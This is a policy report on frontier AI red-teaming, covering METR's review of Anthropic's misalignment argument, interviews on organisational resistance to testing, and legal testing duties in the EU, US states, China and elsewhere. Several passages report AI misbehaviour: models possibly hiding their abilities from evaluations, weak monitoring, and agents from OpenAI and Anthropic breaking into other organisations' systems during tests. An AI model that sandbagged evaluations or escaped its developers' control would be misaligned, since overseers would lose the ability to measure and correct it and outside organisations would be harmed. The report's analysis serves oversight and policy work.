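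Companies test separately for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also expected its monitoring and other defences to stop much of the harm a misaligned model might try to cause.

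Anthropic asked METR to review this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

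The reason METR gives matters more than the rating. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, the next model may not be safe, even if the company trains and monitors it the same way. The conclusion also depends on tests of what models can do, which would be misleading if a model hid its abilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had none of the employee-like access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement, but it is a good reason to doubt that the published report gives a full picture.

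### How organisations weaken the work

A company can also have capable testers but use them poorly. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about this, for 46 minutes on average. They included company red-teamers, engineers who red-teamed alongside another job, staff of outside testing firms and five university researchers. The interviewees had tested products such as a shopping site, a weather service, a school tutor and a therapy chatbot.

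Eleven participants said that red-teaming started only after engineers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding is expensive, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another had found a way into the controls of an AI weather system, a flaw the defenders had no means of fixing. His team's false disaster reports at first amused his managers, who thought of using them for publicity. When the managers understood how serious the flaw was, they angrily ordered the team to stop.

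Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also describe companies that test only what a regulator will check. One participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the "second least compliant" in AI safety, because the regulator would go after the worst.

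Red-teamers can also become too familiar with the people whose work they test. One participant said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in ways those colleagues expect. Another participant's manager told them to ignore attacks already described online, assuming engineers had fixed them. That assumption is often wrong and easy to test, so companies rerun old attacks on new models.

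The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team had only four part-time interns. People in that position will find it hard to insist on a delay. One woman said her company gradually shifted the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained of its effects or left. Most participants worked for companies that offered no formal psychological support.

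These findings don't prove that frontier companies behave the same way. The sample was small, Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and some of the most striking claims come from one person. The participants also made little use of automated attackers, which most of them distrusted, while OpenAI has built its own and trains models on the results. But frontier companies have similar incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic also test finished or nearly finished models shortly before launch, and their testers also report to people who want to release the models. Testing earlier, as Ren and colleagues recommend, would help because problems are easier to fix while engineers can still change the design.

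### The "security theater" debate

In the title of a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues asked whether AI red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They objected that companies used the word "red-teaming" for very different activities, with no agreed scope or reporting standard. According to Ren and colleagues, Feffer's group wanted organisations to define each campaign's purpose, match it to a realistic threat model, and decide beforehand how to report and fix what testers find.

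Later critics have developed the argument. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming is only for show if nobody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks that the fixes work. Spelda and Stritecky, who are more suspicious of the companies' motives, argue that developers can't provide the guarantees that governments and the public want, so they use testing and announcements about it to make their safety claims acceptable.

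The companies' best reply is what they have fixed. OpenAI credits CAISI and UK AISI with "meaningful improvements" to its products, and can point to specific flaws that no longer exist. The companies also don't generally claim that red-teaming is enough. OpenAI told NIST that red-teaming alone can't measure risk, and Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

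An exercise that finds a way to take over a user's session, and gets it closed within a day, has made people safer, so red-teaming isn't only for show. The complaint about reporting still stands, because a company can do excellent work in private and publish a summary that nobody outside can assess. OpenAI recently said that four private organisations found no severe jailbreak in Astra, but it didn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

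## What the law requires now

Companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union must now by law red-team those models and document the results, but they choose most of the tests and decide which results are good enough. China requires a more rigid kind of test before a chatbot is released to the public. In the United States, no federal or state law in force directly requires red-teaming, although California can fine large developers that break their published testing promises.

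### The American order of 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report red-team results but did not require them to do any red-teaming. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The developers had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their models' results in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write.

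Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for these risks had no results to hand over. The interim list left out chemical and nuclear weapons, even though a model could fall under the order because it was useful for making them.

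The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one addition). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because even a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

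### The EU's duty to test

The EU put its duty in a statute, which is much harder to undo. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists their other main duties as assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack.

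A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission is reviewing it. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

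An annex to the act names red-teaming as an example of the adversarial testing that a provider must describe in its technical documentation. But Article 55 does not specify how many attacks to try, which harms to test for or what counts as a pass. A recital, which helps courts interpret the act, calls for testing "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, and for internal or independent testing "as appropriate". A company that used only its own staff as testers would not obviously be breaking the act.

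### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the act, but following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused in 2025, so it has to show some other way that it meets Article 55.

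The Code lists red-teaming as one of several possible evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies. But signatories must also test whether their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and the more their case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. This amounts to a duty to red-team for any company that can no longer show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

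Signatories must look at four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. Ordinary explosives are not on this list. Chatbots gave GAO's investigators help with planning a bombing, but a company would have to look at that risk only if it had identified it as a further systemic risk.

The Code also requires each testing team to have both technical skill and knowledge of the field, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work might show. Testers should get a helpful-only version of the model, where one exists, and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's threat model would.

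Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The second exception could be abused, because a company whose contracts put off good evaluators could truthfully report that nobody suitable had come forward. Such a company would still have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

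After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the public model and to its least protected version. It may not retaliate against them for publishing, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. This is a clear improvement on the contracts that let OpenAI refuse publication altogether. But the company can delay findings for longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk, and it will often be able to argue that about a biological jailbreak.

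Before release, the company sends a report with all the relevant results to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The report has to explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more. This should let officials judge how thoroughly the company searched for jailbreaks.

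The company must not release the model if it judges the risk unacceptable, but it sets the criteria itself. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its biological and chemical thresholds. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement, and the AI Office could reasonably ask Anthropic what it is measuring.

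### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. In May 2026 it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, but still had no access after four or five meetings with the company. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that UK AISI had already tested the model, although it had no legal power to demand access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its own models. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised that the EU would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

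Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

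The Commission began by writing to dozens of companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported on 2 September. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports more than 30 requests, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity.

Boursorama also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official expected this to happen again. The Commission can fine an American company for withholding a model, but a fine doesn't help much if the US government has forbidden the company to share it.

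### Whether the act covers tests before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Most red-teaming happens before release, so these exclusions look like a large gap.

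The exemption probably matters little for ordinary red-teaming. Once a company puts a model on the market, Article 55 requires it to be able to show that it tested the model. The company could hardly launch an untested model and argue that the missing tests would have been exempt. The exemption matters much more when the testing does damage or when the company never releases the model.

Both happened in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the act's main architects, complained that the law does not apply to research or testing and so leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments. Regnier disagreed, telling Boursorama that the act can apply even in the testing phase if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto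 Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, but the exemption's wording has no exception for escapes. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission has a stronger case when the model was already on the market, because testing it is no longer research before release.

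The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI never intended to release it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may still cover models used only inside a company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. It says that a model can count as being on the market when a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can apply to models used in internal processes essential to a product sold to others.

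On this view, the act could cover an unreleased model that writes code for a public chatbot. A prototype used only for benchmark tests would be much easier to describe as research. The Commission would also need to show a connection with the EU, which is harder for a model that stays on a company's American servers.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's inquiries in October. The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, and that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court may eventually have to decide whether that amounts to a breach. Until then,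 a cautious company will assume that an unsafe test can break the law even if the model never goes on sale.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Descriptions of such laws often fail to distinguish four duties: to publish a safety framework, to follow it, to submit to an audit and to test the model.

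SB 53 clearly contains the first two. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

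The second duty makes a company's voluntary promises close to legally binding. If its framework promises that chemists will red-team each major model before release, releasing one without that testing becomes a violation. But a promise of "appropriate" testing would be nearly impossible to break, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Some frameworks were already vague before the law passed.

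When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the law requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. A large developer could no longer release a model without a report, as xAI did with Grok 4. But the law does not require any particular test, so the report could describe poor testing.

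California's law covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A bombing planned with a chatbot's help would fall outside the definition, however many people died.

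New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline could help a regulator warn other companies, though a company may still know very little about an incident after three days.

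Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds the third duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit may involve no red-teaming, only a check that the company ran the tests it promised and kept honest records. That check would still be valuable, since outsiders now mostly have to take the company's word for it.

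Illinois may have trouble finding auditors who are both expert and independent. Since *Trust but Verify* was written, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override state laws, and it is discussing bills on testing.

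### The voluntary federal tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory government licensing, preclearance or permits. Alarm in Washington over Mythos helped change the administration's mind about safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

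Under the review described by the Congressional Research Service, the National Security Agency and other agencies are meant to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which determines whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government gets 30 days to examine the model before the company gives it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the EU's Code, about the same amount of time is adequate for a single evaluation.

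The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It covers only cybersecurity. CAISI tests for biological and other national security risks under separate voluntary agreements. In May it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway objects that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and is not independent of the companies. Tests that depend on companies' cooperation can still produce useful findings, as UK AISI's have, but a company could stop answering CAISI's questions if it disliked them.

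Semafor reports that the White House discussed the new framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish its details. It points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. It also suggests that the tests' real use is to show the government early what models can do, which the government would naturally want to keep private.

Hiding the test questions makes sense because a company could train its model on them, but there is much less reason to hide which models the framework covers, how many the government has examined or what happens when one does badly. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has taken part. Semafor cites a Politico report that the tests would cover only the top products of American developers, which would leave out cheaper models and foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if companies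 decline to take part or 30 days proves too short.

Even when testing is voluntary, the government has other powers over AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily. In some ways this is worse for a company than a legal duty to test. Anthropic was free to decline a government review, but it had no published standard for which findings would lead to its product being taken off the market.

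### The UK, China and South Korea

The UK does not appear to have a general legal duty to test frontier models before release. UK AISI has tested more of these models than most regulators have, but it does so by agreement with the companies. The testing provisions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would permit certain tests for child abuse material but would not require any.

China does require a test before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes public chatbots. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and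 the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

This is stricter than the EU's rule in that it sets a pass mark. But fixed questions with a required score are closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming. The 2024 standard also deals mainly with political and social content, discrimination and personal rights, and much less with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company can pass by preparing for the expected questions, the narrow kind of compliance that testers in China described to Ren and colleagues.

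South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not specifically require adversarial testing, though the risk of misuse is hard to assess without it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would do little to deter a frontier company, so the act depends much more on the ministry's power to order corrections.

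### The regimes compared

| Regime | Must the company red-team? | Who tests | What the company must report | If it does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk, mostly by methods it chooses | Its own staff and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators | Technical documentation and, under the Code, a full report before release | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
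| US order of 2023 | No | The company, if it chose to | Results of any relevant red-teaming | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US framework of 2026 | No | Government agencies, if the company agrees | Nothing | No penalty |
| California, SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises it | The company decides | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
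| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Not directly | The company decides, with yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Framework and serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York | Up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| China | It must pass a test with set questions, which need not involve an attacker | The company or an assessor it hires | A security assessment before launch | Regulators can block or suspend the service |
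| South Korea | Not specifically, but it must assess risks | The company | Results of its risk management | Orders to correct faults, and fines of up to 30 million won |
| UK | No general duty | UK AISI, if the company agrees | Nothing | No penalty |

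## Should red-teaming be a legal duty

The EU already requires companies to red-team their most capable models. In late 2026, politicians in the United States, the UK and Australia were discussing whether to do the same or go further. The discussion is confusing because "mandatory testing" can mean four things: a duty to test, to use independent testers, to submit to government testing, or to pass a test before release.

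### Four duties that go by one name

The model corrected the chemist's faulty weapons plan in two of ten attempts, and what happens next depends on which duty the law imposes.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Run the campaign and keep a record | Choose its own testers, and release the model whatever they find |
| To use independent testers | Let outsiders run the tests or check them | Pick outsiders it likes, unless the law prevents this, and release the model anyway |
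| To submit to government testing | Give officials the model before release | Release it over their objections |
| To pass | Meet a set standard before release | Challenge the result, while the model stays off the market |

A company can support mandatory testing without agreeing that anyone should be able to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the company's plan for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan's main requirement is an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

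Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes much further. It would create a licensing system in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### The arguments for compulsion

Companies have a conflict of interest because they earn money by releasing models, and a serious finding can delay a release. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and others in telling Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent. FAR.AI could gain work from such a requirement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is true of most of the evidence, but GAO tested four chatbots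 without asking permission.

The best argument against a legal duty to red-team is that the leading companies already test their models. Even thezvi, who wants much stricter rules, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it would be insane for them not to. A simple duty to test would therefore change little at OpenAI or Anthropic. The conflict of interest in companies testing their own models is a better argument for independent testers than for more testing.

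Competition makes the conflict worse, because a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. If the law required every company to spend that month on testing, none would lose customers to a competitor that skipped it.

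The usual objection is that foreign companies would not have to wait. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, warned in August that requiring tests before release would slow American companies "horribly" and let China win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Sacks compared the idea to drug and aircraft approvals, which he said take years. A delay that long would be disastrous for an AI company, but the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. A law can also apply to any company that sells in the country, wherever it is based.

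People who never used the model can also get hurt, such as bystanders at a bombing. They did not agree to the chatbot's terms of service, and neither did the Australian government, whose health website an OpenAI agent infiltrated in 2026. Victims may sue, as opponents of regulation can point out, but it would be hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to an attack, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

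Finally, a law could set a minimum for everyone. The accord that Musk, Altman, Amodei and other executives signed with Trump in September includes internal and external safety audits but is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). xAI broke a voluntary promise with Grok 4, and such promises are weakest for the companies most tempted to break them. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

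A legal minimum for red-teaming could become all that companies do. This seems more likely at companies that now do more than their rivals than at those that do almost nothing, so a minimum should help most at the companies that test least.

### The arguments against

There is no agreed standard for a company to meet. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says the government can't block models above a danger threshold until someone can measure it (Business Standard, *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) supports his point. It notes that the rigour of red-teaming varies widely, and cites a review in which no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

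Work on standards has started. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the group advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

This is a strong objection to requiring companies to pass red-teaming tests, but a weak one to requiring them to run the tests. A company can run a campaign and report how it did so before anyone agrees on a pass mark, and those reports would help regulators choose one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to produce evidence is a sensible response to both dangers.

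Another objection is that companies would test only what the law lists. thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already wrote one document for California's law and kept a separate policy "for real". Interviews in China by Ren and colleagues suggest this worry is justified. A law can make evasion harder by letting someone outside the company choose the testers and some of the tests, but it can't make a company want to find its own faults.

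Sacks also objects to the cost. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. He says large labs can absorb fixed costs, especially when they have only one family of models, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build.

A rough calculation shows why company size matters. If a campaign needs ten specialists for 20 business days, their wages come to about $200,000, assuming each earns $265,000 a year, the middle of the range Anthropic advertises for most of its weapons posts. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 10% for one that takes in $2 million. Computing, security and delay would raise the cost for both companies.

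So Sacks is right about small companies, but a law could exempt them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most businesses with a custom model would be far below these thresholds.

However, a law that exempts every small developer will fail to cover some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards are left.

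Desai suspects that the leading companies want barriers they can define themselves. That is a reason to keep them from writing the tests, even in voluntary schemes. Masnick (2026), in *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad*, complains that the White House's unpublished testing framework left everyone outside the leading companies guessing at its contents. With a public law, small companies could at least read the requirements.

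More testing also means that more people hold dangerous findings. Anthropic, which wants a duty to use outside evaluators, would require them to protect sensitive versions of a model in proportion to the possible harm. This would help, but METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that good evaluators are also targets. Keeping fewer copies is safer too, so outside testers should work on the company's computers or in a government facility rather than each storing the results.

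Experts are scarce too, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. But the shortage may be manageable if the law covers only frontier labs, of which the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five. If each lab released five covered models a year, and each model needed a 20-day test in each of four fields, that would be 2,000 days of work for one team, or enough to occupy about nine teams all year. A government could find nine good teams with difficulty, but it could not find enough if the law covered a hundred developers.

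### Proposals in late 2026

Senator Hassan requested GAO's covert test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. One of the committee's first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Hassan has called for legislation but hasn't yet said which of the four duties she wants. GAO's results suggest having testers unknown to the company test released products, which differs from what most current proposals would require.

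On 30 November, Amodei published the outline of a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The testing would be independent, and the government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei therefore supports something close to a legal duty to pass safety tests.

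Anthropic's framework from June is more cautious about blocking models. Under one of its options, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator with too little time, or when a company's risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe. Officials could not block a model just because they disagreed with the evaluators. Another option would make the agency go to court first. Anthropic has plainly thought about how a government might abuse this power, which is understandable given that export controls forced it to withdraw Fable 5 that same month.

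Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture in response to Amodei's outline. He had already called an earlier version a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences. Delay is a real danger if one agency must approve every model. It is less of a danger if companies can choose among several licensed evaluators, but they may then choose the most lenient one.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short policy paper, treats AI like nuclear material and dangerous germs. The paper is unsigned, so readers can't check who wrote it or what interest its writers have in the matter. It proposes a common hazard scale, which NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access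 to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards matched the level.

This would combine government testing with a standard to test against, which OpenAI's plan seems to lack. But six months is very little time to agree on a scale that the companies have failed to produce in several years. The paper compares this scale with biosafety levels, which are rules for handling known germs, whereas the hard part with a new model is finding out how dangerous it is. The paper discusses penalties only in its section on military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that hid a dangerous fault in a consumer chatbot.

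Besides the MONITOR Act, Congress has a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been working in September on a draft that would have overridden those laws.

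Any of these bills would probably need some Republican votes. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. If all of them voted for a bill, it would need four more senators to get past a filibuster, or eleven more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto by Trump. Republican Senator Ted Cruz hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. So a narrow duty to test for biological and cyber risks has a better chance than a licence.

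Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models and to let a new regulator impose "significant penalties" (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The government has not yet said which companies the duty would cover or when it would start.

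In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, requirements for safety evidence before release and a power to stop. But the UK AI Security Institute, which does the testing, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop good practice with the industry and is not seeking to mandate requirements. The institute has a reason to take this position, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access.

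### What banks and nuclear plants show

Amodei suggests bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators, and the unsigned framework cites banks and nuclear plants. Both industries have compulsory tests in which people play the attacker.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Supervisors select the firms whose failure would matter most, and these must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. A provider of threat intelligence first works out who would plausibly attack the firm and how. The testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test.

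The law requires outside testers to have certification or a formal code of conduct, insurance and a record of similar work. The person leading the team needs at least five years' experience. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff with permission, but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from outside the firm.

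The test has no pass mark. The firm sends the supervisor its findings and a plan for repairs, and the supervisor confirms that the test followed the rules. This is close to a duty to test combined with a duty to use independent testers. An advantage is that a bank doesn't lose its licence for finding a weakness in its own security.

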